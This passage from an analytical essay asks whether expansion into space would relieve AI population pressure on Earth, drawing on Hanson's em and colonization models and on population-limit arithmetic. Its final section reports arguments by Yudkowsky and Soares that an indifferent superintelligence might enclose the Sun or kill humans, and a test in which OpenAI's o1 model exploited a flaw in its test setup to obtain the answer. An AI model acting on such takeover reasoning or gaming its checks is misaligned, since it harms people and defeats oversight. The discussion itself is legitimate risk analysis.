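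Some training methods need much less communication between machines. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each group of machines trains its own copy of a model for about 500 steps before the groups combine their results. If each step took six seconds, the groups would communicate every 50 minutes, and a delay of 2.6 seconds would be trivial. However, sending a full set of results that often for a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would require a link of about two gigabits per second. The researchers tested the method on far smaller models, so how well it would work at that size is less certain.

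In May 2025, the startup Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model it had trained by reinforcement learning on computers around the world. Separate machines attempted practice problems and sent in their answers, and the training system could learn from answers produced by a slightly outdated version of the model. This method suits distant computers well because a machine can keep working while it waits for an update.

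These cases count against the idea that communication delay alone would keep an AI population concentrated. They are weaker evidence about Hanson's cities, since an office of kilo-ems in constant conversation would notice delays that would barely affect a training run. All of them also took place on Earth, with technicians nearby to replace broken parts. But an AI economy could plausibly keep its negotiations and markets in a few dense centers and run its long calculations wherever power was cheapest, including low orbit, where several companies now want to put data centers.

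### What a dense city takes from the rest of Earth

Hanson says that most ems would live in a few very dense cities and leave most of the rest of Earth to humans, "because the emulations don't want it". A circular city with a radius of 15 km would cover about 700 square kilometers, or 0.0005% of Earth's land. Humans would lose little by staying out of it, and they might have to, because the temperatures, pressures and chemicals inside an em city could be toxic to people, according to the *Infrastructure* chapter of *The Age of Em*.

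The city's power supply would take up far more room. Hanson estimated in 1994 that a kilo-em on very advanced hardware would use about 60 watts. A trillion kilo-ems would therefore use 60 trillion watts, three times as much as humanity uses now. A solar panel that converts a fifth of the 200 watts of sunlight per square meter at a good desert site yields 40 watts per square meter. The city would need about 1.5 million square kilometers of panels, which is roughly the area of Mongolia, about 2,000 times the area of the city, and 1% of Earth's land. After fewer than seven further doublings of power use, the panels would cover all of Earth's land. Nuclear power would need much less land, but it would release the same amount of heat in the city.

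Getting rid of that heat might determine where the city could be. Hanson imagines branching pipes that fill about half of the city's volume, carrying in an ice slurry and carrying out near-boiling water. If the pipes brought in water just above freezing instead, removing 60 trillion watts would take about 150,000 cubic meters per second, roughly three-quarters of the Amazon's flow. Ice would reduce the amount, since melting it absorbs heat, but the city would still need an ocean or a very large river. In orbit, the same population would need about 65,000 square kilometers of room-temperature radiators, nearly the area of Ireland. Cooling may therefore be a stronger reason than conversation to keep a dense city on Earth, though a population spread thinly through space would be easier to cool.

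Concentration would also make land prices very uneven. A coast with cold, deep water and good power connections would have what Ricardo called "peculiar advantages of situation", and its owner could charge for them even if land elsewhere stayed cheap. Hanson suggests that people try to guess where em cities will appear and buy real estate there. Humans who owned no such land might still find plenty of room to live elsewhere, but they would have to compete with the cities for electricity.

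Ems might still change the land they did not live on. Hanson notes that ems, made in factories from mined materials, could survive the death of nature and would be less eager than people to save it. They might want to mine a forest or a desert, or cover it with solar panels, even if they had no wish to live there.

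## The case that expansion only postpones scarcity

If the pull of dense cities on Earth turns out to be weak and AI populations do move into space, they would have far more energy and matter, but their numbers would keep growing. Several scientists have calculated that new territory could not support an exponentially growing population for very long, even with ships that travel at the speed of light.

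### Emigration to the stars

The first calculations were about humans. In *Interstellar Migration and the Population Problem*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1959) answered people who expected rockets to carry off Earth's surplus population. He thought nobody could live comfortably on the other planets of the solar system, so emigrants would have to travel at least to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, 4.3 light-years away. On very optimistic assumptions about nuclear engines, the trip would take 350 years. He based the cost of a ship on the weight of a nuclear submarine, 60,000 pounds per crew member. At $50 a pound, each emigrant would cost $3 million. Sending away the three million people the US was adding each year would have cost 20 times the national income.

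The passengers would also need strict birth control for about ten generations, which supporters of emigration hoped to avoid. At the growth rate of the time, the ships would hold six times Earth's population before the first one arrived. Hardin's later book, *Living within Limits* (1993), compares the 2.2 billion people the world gained in 28 years with the twelve NASA put on the Moon in that period.

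Most of this does not apply to AI. An AI could make the trip switched off, and a small ship could carry the machines to build everything else on arrival. But in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), the radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner made an argument that does not depend on cost. He assumed perfect technology, with ships that travel at almost the speed of light. Humanity was growing by 2% a year, so the volume of settled space would have to grow by 2% a year too. Once its radius reached 150 light-years, its edge would be moving at the speed of light, and population growth would have to slow down.

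Von Hoerner calculated that this would happen after 500 years, when people had filled 30,000 habitable planets. He seems to have mistaken the volume of the sphere, in cubic parsecs, for the number of stars in it. By his own figure for the density of stars, the sphere has about 1,900 habitable planets, which people would fill in about 380 years. The difference is only about 120 years because a growing population needs just four more doublings to fill sixteen times as many planets.

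### The limit set by the speed of light

If settlers spread in every direction at speed v, they reach a volume of (4/3)π(vt)³ after t years. That volume grows by a fraction 3/t per year. Once a population has filled all the space it can reach, growing any faster than that leaves fewer resources for each member.

Doubling the volume means increasing the radius by a factor of about 1.26, the cube root of two, so the next doubling takes about 0.26t. After a century of expansion, the limit is 3% a year and the next doubling takes 26 years. After a millennium, the limit falls to 0.3% a year and the next doubling takes 260 years.

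The limit does not depend on the speed v. Settlers who travel ten times as fast reach 1,000 times as much space in the same time, which is a one-time gain of about ten doublings. A population that doubles every month would use up that gain in about ten months.

The formula also overstates the limit, because it assumes that stars fill space evenly. The Milky Way is a disc roughly 1,000 light-years thick. Once settlers reach its upper and lower surfaces, they can only spread sideways, and the limit falls to 2/t. In a passage from *Engines of Creation* reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *The Cassandra Prophecy*, the engineer Eric Drexler concludes that unchecked population growth would outrun the resources of space within one or two thousand years.

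Better technology could run more minds on the same energy, but efficiency has limits too. Closing the gap between today's chips and Landauer's limit would allow roughly 10 to 13 more doublings, or about a year of growth if the population doubled every month. Hanson also expects innovation to run out eventually. In an extract from *The Age of Em* in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he calculates that another million years of growth at the last century's rates would multiply the economy by 10³⁰⁰⁰, which he thinks is physically impossible.

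### A population that doubles every month

Hanson's em economy doubles every few weeks. The Sun emits 2.2 billion times as much power as Earth receives from it, a difference of about 31 doublings. If an AI population already used as much power as Earth receives from the Sun and doubled every month, it would be using the Sun's entire output in two years and seven months, provided construction could keep pace.

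The shortage would arrive with little warning. After two years, the population would still be using less than 1% of the Sun's light, and a month before the shortage, half of the light would still be unused.

Other stars are too far away to help. A ship that left on the first day at nearly the speed of light would still be 20 months from Alpha Centauri when the population reached the limit of the Sun's output. If growth continued at the same rate, the population would need the light of a million Suns by the time the ship arrived. Alpha Centauri's three stars together emit about twice as much light as the Sun, enough for another seven weeks of growth.

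The outcome at the limit is less certain. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that fast-expanding civilizations may collapse. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) replies that growth could slow instead. But a slowdown is enough for Malthus's argument. If copying is still cheap, growth slows because income per head has fallen to the cost of running a mind. AI populations would then have a reason to bid for Earth's resources again.

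### Why the galaxy does not solve the problem

The NASA engineer Harry Jones, in *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*, accepts that growth would exhaust the Sun's output. He calculates that an economy already using all the sunlight that reaches Earth would reach that limit in 779 years at 2.8% growth, or 1,967 years at 1.1%. But he argues that exponential growth could continue if people settled the galaxy.

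His own figures do not support this. The Sun's light output would have to double about 35 times to match that of all the galaxy's stars. A population that already used all the Sun's light and grew 1.1% a year would need all the galaxy's light about 2,200 years later. Jones estimates that settling the galaxy would take a million years at a tenth of light speed, or 15 million years at a hundredth of light speed with 500-year stops. Even if it took only a million years, the light available to the population would double just once every 29,000 years on average.

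Growth around a single star can be exponential for a while because the first settlers have plenty of room, but the civilization as a whole cannot keep growing exponentially because most settled stars soon have only settled neighbors. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) illustrates this with settlements along a line, where the outermost settlement could launch a hundred ships but has only one free site next to it. In three dimensions there are more free sites, but still only at the edge.

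### How long the delay would last

A long delay could still be very valuable. The times in the table are measured from when AI populations use as much power as Earth receives from the Sun. The last column ignores travel time, so it shows when the population would need the galaxy's light, although it could not get that light by then.

| Doubling time | Years until it needs all the Sun's output | Years until it needs all the galaxy's starlight |
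| --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| One year | 31 | 66 |
| Ten years | 310 | 660 |
| 41 years (world energy supply at its 2025 growth rate) | about 1,300 | about 2,700 |

At today's rate of growth, expansion into space would bring thirteen centuries of abundance before scarcity returned. That would be an enormous benefit, and nobody can plan that far ahead, so the eventual return of scarcity is a poor reason to dismiss space. If the population doubled every year, however, scarcity would return in 31 years. With monthly doubling, it would return within most governments' terms in office, after only 31 months.

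The same delay would feel much longer to fast minds. A kilo-em would experience 2.6 years as 2,600. The AI population might therefore see its expansion into the solar system as a long golden age, while humans on Earth would barely have time to adjust to it.

### Whether growth would stop by choice

Von Hoerner extrapolated the population trend of the previous 2,000 years and found that it led to an infinite human population in 2026, which he took as a sign that something drastic would happen first. Instead, people chose to have fewer children. The number of births peaked in 2012, according to Vallstrom. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) grants that Malthus's conclusion follows from his premises, but says people wrongly assume those premises were true at any given point in history.

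Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, argued that any civilization must keep its population growth close to zero to avoid severe overcrowding, whatever its biology or customs. They added that a society of immortals would need stricter population control than one of mortals. This would apply to AI minds, which need not age. But even if a civilization would be better off without growth, its individual members may have no reason to limit it.

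Vallstrom suggests that advanced AIs might see no point in settling a whole galaxy, because extra resources bring less and less benefit. Studies of humans find that well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount of well-being but costs twice as much as the last. Vallstrom thinks this could explain why astronomers have found no sign of advanced AIs. Jones concludes from the same lack of signs that humans are apparently alone in the galaxy, so it is weak evidence for either view.

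Diminishing benefits are a good reason for a mind to limit its own consumption, but they matter much less to a mind that wants more copies of itself or to a company that earns money from each copy. Twice as much power runs twice as many copies, and the company will want more copies as long as each one earns more than it costs.

This is also why falling human birth rates are a poor guide to how AI populations will grow. Children rarely repay what their parents spend on them, but an AI could repay the cost of its creation very quickly, as the researcher Carl Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023.

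### What a limit on copying would require

A limit on copying would relieve the pressure on Earth even if no AI ever left. But it would have to bind nearly everyone. Shulman points out that a single willing copier could fill whatever resources were available to it. Suppose one AI in a billion copies itself every month, its copies do the same, and all the others stop. After 30 months, the copiers make up half the population.

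Groups that grow more slowly would not necessarily lose anything they owned. In a reply to Hanson, Econlib (2009) notes that less fertile families can become a small fraction of the population without shrinking in number. Shulman describes something similar with AIs, where some jurisdictions divide their resources among huge populations while others stay small and rich. If property rights were secure, humans on Earth could be one of the small, rich groups, but people who lived on wages would still have to compete with AI copies.

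Sharing resources equally would remove this protection. Shulman considers a basic income for every mind, funded by a tax on natural resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tax raises $1 trillion a year for 10 billion minds. Each mind gets $100 a year and costs $1 a year to run. Making copies is then profitable until there are a trillion minds, when each one's income only covers its running cost. If the population doubled every month, it would reach a trillion in less than seven months.

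One remedy Shulman discusses is a law requiring anyone who creates a mind to give it a minimum amount of wealth. If the minimum were $100, an owner with $1 million could create at most 10,000 minds. The population could then grow only as fast as its wealth, which would stop Malthus's loop. Critics would object that the law prevented the creation of minds who would have lived far better than people do today, only because they would lower the average.

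Somebody would have to enforce the law. Assadi describes three conditions, any of which could in principle limit this kind of competition: a world government, strong agreements among many powers, or defenses so good that a community can safely ignore faster-growing rivals. With such defenses, a community could limit copying even if its neighbors did not. Assadi also suggests that AI systems could enforce rules for a very long time, because error correction could preserve their goals and their operators could reset them if the goals drifted.

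The enforcers would also have to find illegal copies. Copying software is easy to hide, but running a large population takes chips and power, which the enforcers could monitor. In space they could look for heat, since computers have to radiate the energy they use. A small operation would be much harder to find, and if it doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times larger after a year.

Inside the solar system, distance would not be a serious obstacle to enforcement, because a signal from Neptune takes only about four hours to reach Earth. But news of a violation at Alpha Centauri would take 4.3 years to arrive, and enforcers from Earth would need at least as long to make the trip. Over both delays, a population that doubled every month could double more than 100 times if it had the resources, so it would have filled that system long before they got there.

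Settlers could take enforcers of growth limits with them. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) discusses a civilization that allows exponential growth at its frontier but enforces limits wherever resources run short. The rules and the means to enforce them would have to be on the first ships, since Earth could do little about settlers who left without them.

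## The race for unclaimed space and what it leaves behind

Unless the first ships carry rules and the means to enforce them, resources beyond the solar system go to whoever reaches them first. These unowned resources are called the cosmic commons. A race to claim them could waste much of them, just as fishing fleets without quotas buy bigger engines to chase the same fish. The race would affect humans on Earth mainly by influencing when AI populations left for other stars and who still lived around the Sun afterward.

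### Hanson's model of the race

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out how settlers in such a race would behave. He wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. He treats space as a desert dotted with oases, such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and builds a colony from local materials, and the colony later launches its own seeds.

In the model, the first seed to reach an oasis keeps it, because claims to unvisited stars are hard to enforce. Technology has stopped improving, and everyone has the same machines. Settlers differ in what they want, and each colony tends to want the same things as the colony that founded it. There is also nothing to gain from developing neighboring oases together. Hanson states this last assumption more openly in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a chapter about life a million years from now.

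The last assumption is the reverse of what Hanson expects in em cities, where crowding makes everyone more productive. The result depends heavily on this assumption. Hanson points out that in recent times, economies of scale have let people far behind a frontier compete well with people on it, but his frontier settlers face no such competition.

A colony succeeds if its seeds reach new oases intact. Hanson writes the number that do as

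G = R/(C × A)

where R is the colony's resources after it has paid for a launch site, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. R rises the longer the colony waits. A rises with distance, because dust and breakdowns destroy more seeds on longer flights. A colony that can afford 100 seeds, on a route that one seed in 20 survives, has a G of 5.

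Let x be the distance from one colony to the next, and T the time from one landing to the next, including the wait and the flight. Settlers at the front of the expansion, the colonization wavefront, choose the plan that maximizes x/T while keeping G at 1 or more, because their line would die out if G fell below 1.

G does not stay above 1 at the front either. If a group there could multiply, some of its members could use the surplus to leave earlier or fly farther. They would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until there is no surplus left, so on average exactly one seed from each launch survives to found a colony, no matter how many seeds are launched.

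Settlers at the front have more unclaimed resources ahead of them than anyone else, but they don't get rich because they use all they can get for speed. Hanson compares their lives to those of wild plants and animals, or of humans at subsistence. Their spare income goes toward covering more distance, rather than toward having more children as in Malthus's loop.

### When colonists would leave home

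Hanson also derives that if every light-year of flight is equally dangerous, colonists at the front do not launch until growth at their oasis has started to slow.

Waiting lets a colony send its seed farther. When the danger is constant, each doubling of the colony's resources adds a fixed number of light-years to the distance its one surviving seed can travel. While growth is speeding up, another year of waiting adds more distance than the average year so far, so the colony should wait. It should leave when an extra year adds no more than the average. Hanson reaches the same conclusion without assuming constant danger for a wave of settlement that has reached a steady speed.

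He applies this to our descendants, if the first emigrants already behave like settlers at the front. Growth has sped up over human history, from a doubling every thousand years under farming to one every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, nobody would leave in earnest until growth began to slow.

"Home" here means the solar system. The Moon, the asteroids and every orbit around the Sun belong to the same oasis as Earth, so AI populations could move there at any time without launching a seed in Hanson's sense. We therefore can't tell directly from the rule whether they would leave Earth for nearby space.

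The rule still gives little hope that expansion to the stars would relieve Earth. Hanson pictures a colony starting on the best resources at its oasis, such as asteroids with useful elements and strong sunlight, and growing more slowly as these run out and it turns to worse ones. Earth is among the good sites that would be used early. If the model is right, the rush to the stars would begin only after AI populations had worked through much of the solar system, too late to spare Earth the first round of bidding for its resources.

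### An example with numbers

This example uses invented numbers, not Hanson's, to show how the parts fit together. The unit of resources is the amount needed to build one seed, so C = 1. A colony's resources grow as R = s³, where s is the number of centuries since landing, so it has enough for one seed after a century and eight after two. Seeds fly at half the speed of light. A = exp(0.1x), with x in light-years, so about 10% of the seeds still flying are destroyed in each light-year.

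For one seed to survive on average, s³ must equal exp(0.1x). A colony that waits s centuries can therefore reach x = 30 ln s light-years.

| Wait before launch (years) | Seeds launched | Distance flown (light-years) | Wait plus flight (years) | Speed of the front (fraction of light speed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 3 | 12 | 174 | 0.070 |
| 200 | 8 | 21 | 242 | 0.086 |
| 272 | 20 | 30 | 332 | 0.090 |
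| 400 | 64 | 42 | 483 | 0.086 |
| 600 | 216 | 54 | 708 | 0.076 |

The colony does best to wait about 272 years, when its resources are growing by about 1.1% a year, down from 3% at the end of the first century. It then launches 20 seeds toward stars 30 light-years away. It loses 19, and the survivor lands 60 years after launch.

The seeds fly at half the speed of light, but the front moves at only 0.090 of light speed because the colonists spend most of their time waiting. Seeds flying at almost the speed of light would make the front only about 10% faster. Tougher seeds would help more. Hanson calculates that a trillion ordinary seeds are worth only as much as a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far. With the numbers above, a colony would spend up to 4.5 times as many resources on a seed that faced half the danger per light-year.

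If each colony holds back 10% of its resources and uses the rest for seeds, its best plan is to wait ten years longer, and its line of descendants advances at 0.088 of light speed, about 3% slower than before. These small delays add up. After about 35 stops, or a little over 1,000 light-years, the line is one whole flight behind its rivals and starts to find other settlers at the best stars. If each colony held back only 0.1%, the line would travel about 110,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, before it fell that far behind.

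### The region the front has passed

Most settled space eventually lies far behind the front, and Earth would be there from the start. Hanson describes two very different conditions this interior could be in, depending on whether colonies hold back that small reserve.

In the 1998 paper, colonists who fall behind still want what their ancestors wanted, so they try to catch up. If a launch uses enough resources to slow growth, those who remain want to leave as soon as possible. The colonization front leaves the region behind it depleted and almost empty. Hanson compares the front to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched.

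Such a race would leave a great deal behind. Colonists in a hurry wouldn't build anything that took thousands of years to yield a return, so most starlight would go unused. In the example above, a colony stays for 272 years. The Sun has about five billion years left, so even a colony that captured all its light for 272 years would take only about one part in 18 million of what remained. Hanson uses this low rate of use to explain why a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. His model also predicts a visible wall of fresh colonization somewhere far away, and astronomers have not reported one.

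Humans who survived in a solar system that colonizers had stripped and left would have a quiet place to live, with plenty of sunlight and few competitors, but surviving would be hard. Hanson suggests that Earth could be an oasis that an alien colonization front missed by luck when it passed through our region long ago. That kind of luck would not protect Earth from a front that started in our own solar system. Earth would survive only if machines could not turn its crust and oceans into seeds quickly enough to make the effort worthwhile, or if somebody stopped them.

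The quiet might not last either, because Hanson allows for slower waves of settlers who use what the first wave ignored. Earth would be among the first places reached by a second wave from the same origin. At 79% of the first wave's speed, the second would cover half as much space, because 0.79 cubed is about a half.

The 2008 chapter describes the other possibility. A colony can occasionally leave a tiny share of its resources behind and still stay in the race for a long time, as the thousandth in the example suggests. The colonists who remain can give up on the race and develop their oasis. If a few stayed at every oasis, the region would soon fill up. Filling it would take only slightly longer if they stayed at just a few oases, because their descendants would settle the empty ones nearby.

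These stay-behind colonists are hard to predict. The race weakly discourages staying at all, so those who stay do so in spite of it, and Hanson thinks their habits could be more or less arbitrary. They would also be difficult to remove, because in his scenario sending an invasion force between stars takes far more resources than the invaders could gain, even from a moderately developed oasis. Long-range weapons might be able to destroy an oasis, but not capture its resources.

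Once all the space behind the frontier was claimed, humans could fare well or terribly, depending on who had stayed around the Sun. Defenders would have the advantage over attackers, so if the AIs that stayed had agreed to protect Earth, outsiders could not overturn the agreement, but if they had not, outsiders who wanted to help could not get in.

Hanson's defensive advantage also comes from the distance between stars, but an AI population on the Moon would be much closer to Earth. Assadi suggests that isolation may have protected the way of life of the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers in the Indian Ocean, because farmers could not reach their islands until ships improved. Isolation would not protect humans on Earth from AI populations that began on the same planet.

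A government near Earth could stop the race from starting, but perhaps only for a while. As long as the home economy keeps growing or innovating rapidly, the government can send later, richer expeditions to overtake anyone who leaves without permission. Hanson expects this power to fade as growth slows, which in his model is also when colonists want to go. If AI populations doubled every month, they would reach the limit of the Sun's output, and growth would slow, before any ship could reach Alpha Centauri.

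Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now, but he does not claim that the whole scenario is likely. He offers the chapter as a simple baseline for comparing other scenarios, which is its best use here. It shows that a moving frontier could leave the region behind it either empty or full, depending on very small differences in what the settlers choose to keep.

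### Whether kinder settlers would lose the race

In the model, settlers who care about anything except speed seem bound to lose. Assadi calls this possibility Malthusian space colonization, in which agents that exist only to claim more space gradually replace all the others. But he credits Carl Shulman with first arguing, in 2012, that settlers with other aims could avoid this by behaving exactly like the racers until they are safe from competition, and then pursuing those aims.

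Shulman compares two civilizations, one that wants to fill its territory with happy lives and one that wants only to spread. The first must include extra instructions in the seeds it sends out, but these add little to the enormous amount of data a seed already needs to rebuild an industrial economy. If the instructions slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over a journey of ten billion light-years. The expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies out of reach, so neither civilization can travel far enough for such a small handicap to matter. Error correction would also preserve the instructions far more reliably than living things preserve their genes.

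This is a convincing reply to the idea that good intentions are a burden in themselves, but less so if winning requires settlers to burn resources that the kinder ones want to keep. The energy needed rises steeply near the speed of light. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 of light speed multiplies it by 4.7 for a 10% gain in speed, and going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by another 3.5 for a gain of less than 1%.

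A settler with no other use for the energy would spend it on that last 1%, which could be decisive in a long race. Suppose the two civilizations start ten light-years apart, and the careful one travels at 0.99 of light speed and the reckless one at 0.999. Even in the direction leading away from the reckless civilization, it catches up with the careful one after about 1,100 light-years and takes everything beyond. A seed also has to stop when it arrives. If it brakes with a rocket, it must carry the fuel all the way, which can multiply the launch energy many times.

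At perfect efficiency, though, accelerating a one-ton seed to 0.999 of light speed takes only about as much energy as the Sun emits in five millionths of a second. Real launches would need far more, especially with fuel for braking, but the careful civilization could probably match the reckless one's speed without using up much of its star. Hanson's title suggests much more destruction than his model establishes. Neither of his accounts estimates what share of all resources the race would consume, and it could be tiny.

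Rivals could also waste resources by sending too many ships. In a standard economic model of a contest, each rival's share of the prize is proportional to what it spends. Suppose two rivals each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of equal value. Each does best by spending half of what it owns, so together they use up half a galaxy's worth of resources to split the new one equally, which they could have done without spending anything.

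Settlers racing through space could avoid burning up resources for speed by making a deal. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that this works only if both sides want the resources for something. Even an AI that wants only to make paperclips would rather agree to go slowly than burn a galaxy for a 1% gain in speed. Carlsmith calls agents that value the burning itself "locusts", and the other settlers have no deal to offer them. He is also wary of his colleagues' confidence that space warfare favors the defender, since arming against locusts could use up the resources that kinder settlers had hoped to save.

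Simulations give mixed support to the idea that slower settlers lose. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) treats civilizations somewhat like infections that spread between planets, and finds that those with a more sustainable approach spread much more slowly, if at all. This is consistent with Shulman, whose settlers race first and show restraint later. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) compares two strategies on a much larger scale. One expands at 50% of light speed and takes 10 million years to saturate the space it reaches, and the other expands at 52% but takes 100 million years. The more successful strategy can change over time, so a slightly faster front does not guarantee a larger share.

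Even if Shulman's strategy works, it gives patient settlers the strongest reason to use up resources near Earth, where they start, because resources spent early in the race help claim more territory than resources spent late. Humans on Earth would therefore depend on settlers accepting a small delay to spare the solar system. The strategy also requires settlers to put off the benefits for a very long time, and Assadi doubts that people can count on such patience.

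### Frontiers that scientists have measured

Biologists have watched a frontier favor those who spread fastest, as models also predict. In 1935, people released cane toads in northeastern Queensland in a failed attempt to control insect pests. According to *Constructing an Invasion Machine*, the toads advanced by 1 to 15 km a year in the following decades and now advance by 55 to 60 km. Radio tracking shows that toads in the long-settled area move less than 10 meters a night on average, while those at the invasion front move more than 200.

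Biologists call the process spatial sorting, which *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* describes as a spatial analogue of natural selection. The fastest toads reach the edge first, so they mostly breed with one another, and some of their offspring are faster still. The difference is at least partly inherited. In hopping trials filmed with high-speed cameras for *The accelerating anuran*, toads from different regions performed differently even when raised in captivity under the same conditions.

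The toads also show that a population can spread without abandoning the land behind it. Queensland still has toads, though they are less inclined to disperse than those at the frontier. If AI populations sorted themselves in the same way, those that stayed near Earth would be the least eager to expand. That is mildly reassuring, but they would still need land and power.

Laboratory experiments suggest the pattern is less simple. *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions* compared expanding populations of flour beetles with control groups in which the researchers kept reshuffling the beetles' positions. Within eight generations, beetles at the edge had evolved to spread more readily but reproduce more slowly than those in the core. The expansions became slightly faster on average and much less predictable. A similar tradeoff would matter for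 Hanson's settlers, who need to grow fast at each stop as well as travel fast.

Speed can also be a disadvantage when space is limited. In *An evolutionary stable strategy to colonize spatially extended habitats*, Liu, Cremer and colleagues (2019) evolved swimming bacteria to colonize habitats of different sizes and found that each size had its own best speed. The solar system is a small habitat by Hanson's standards, so the settlers who did best there might be quite unlike those who would win a race across the galaxy.

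Luck matters too, at least early on. *Genetic drift and selection in many-allele range expansions* describes colonies grown from four strains of *E. coli* that expanded at different speeds. Selection for speed outweighed chance only after a colony had expanded beyond a certain distance. The first few rounds of space settlement could likewise depend more on who happened to start near a good site than on who was fastest.

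Toads and beetles vary with every generation, but AI settlers could send out identical copies of themselves for as long as their error correction worked. Variation would then have to come from the companies and countries that launched the first seeds. Hanson thinks one or two determined racers among the first colonists would be enough, given many generations. In the example with invented numbers, a front that crossed 50,000 light-years would make almost 1,700 stops, which allows plenty of generations for selection. But if a seed could fly straight to any star in the galaxy, there would be hardly any generations over which selection could act.

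The best evidence about people comes from the United States. Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse, in *Frontier Culture*, tracked the frontier from 1790 to 1890 to measure each county's frontier experience. Long after the frontier closed, people in counties with more frontier experience were still more individualistic and more opposed to redistribution. This was true in cities and rural areas, and in both the North and the South.

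This is partly because individualists were more likely to move there, as with the toads. But the economists also find that living on the frontier made people more individualistic. In an earlier version of their work, Bazzi and colleagues separated the two effects by using changes in national immigration, which sped up or slowed down westward settlement for reasons unrelated to any particular county. They suggest that self-reliance was useful on the frontier because people could get ahead through their own effort.

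If AI settlers changed in a similar way, they might become less willing to support people on Earth. That would be a serious problem for a plan like Moravec's, which taxes automated companies to pay for human pensions. The comparison is loose, since developers could try to fix an AI's values in place before it left. But Congress could still tax frontier counties however much they disliked redistribution, while a government on Earth could not enforce taxes on colonies around other stars.

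## Whether plenty elsewhere protects Earth: the cost of leaving it alone

AI populations that had spread through the solar system could leave Earth its sunlight and lose only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Some people conclude that plenty in space would protect Earth by itself. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic and rejects the conclusion. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit he co-founded.)

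### A small cost and no reason to pay it

Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a hole for sunlight to pass through, giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of the roughly $170 billion that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had when Yudkowsky was writing is $77. Arnault could give a stranger $77 without noticing, but he doesn't because he has no particular wish to. How he spends $77 depends almost entirely on what he wants rather than on how much he owns.

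Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the essay objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. That is about 0.06% of his fortune, more than a million times the share that Earth would need. But he chose those causes himself, and an AI might not choose to help humans. Another commenter replied that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is a more sympathetic request than asking for a gift. That is true only if the AI recognizes their claim to it.

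Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made a similar argument a year earlier in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He responds to the suggestion that an AI would ignore Earth and mine asteroids by arguing that an indifferent AI can take both. It would harvest Earth's biosphere whenever that yielded more energy than it used. It could also kill everyone without touching Earth by enclosing the Sun, which Soares says would freeze the biosphere. A shell inside Earth's orbit would still warm Earth somewhat with infrared, but plants can't grow on infrared.

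He adds that humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them might be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman replied in the comments that guarding each person with several AI police would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

Both arguments assume that at least some AI wants all the energy it can get. Yudkowsky thinks commercial pressure makes this likely, because a company that built an AI content with one solar panel in the woods would consider the project a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also describes a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's setup, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy print the answer. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but much weaker evidence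 that an AI would want a whole star, because o1 was persisting at a task it had been given.

The figure of one part in 2.2 billion also applies only to sunlight. Earth contains about half the matter in the four inner planets, so an AI short of rock and metal would give up much more by sparing it. An AI that wanted only sunlight could manage without Earth, because Mercury alone could supply more than a kilogram of material for every square meter of a shell around the Sun as wide as Earth's orbit.

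### Why trade would not secure the land

Humans might hope to trade their labor for sunlight. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs six hours to make ten hot dogs and four hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs ten hours for either batch. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

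The law compares trading with not trading, rather than with taking the other country's land, and it assumes that Sylvania's workers will still be there whatever they earn. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and many were slaughtered.

By a rough calculation, a person would have to outproduce 3,000 AI workers to be worth more to an indifferent AI than the cropland that feeds that person. The world has about 2,000 square meters of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land might yield 60 kilowatts on average, enough to run 3,000 AI workers if each used 20 watts, as a human brain does. Making food in factories would take less land, so a person would not have to produce as much, but they would still need far more energy than a 20-watt AI worker.

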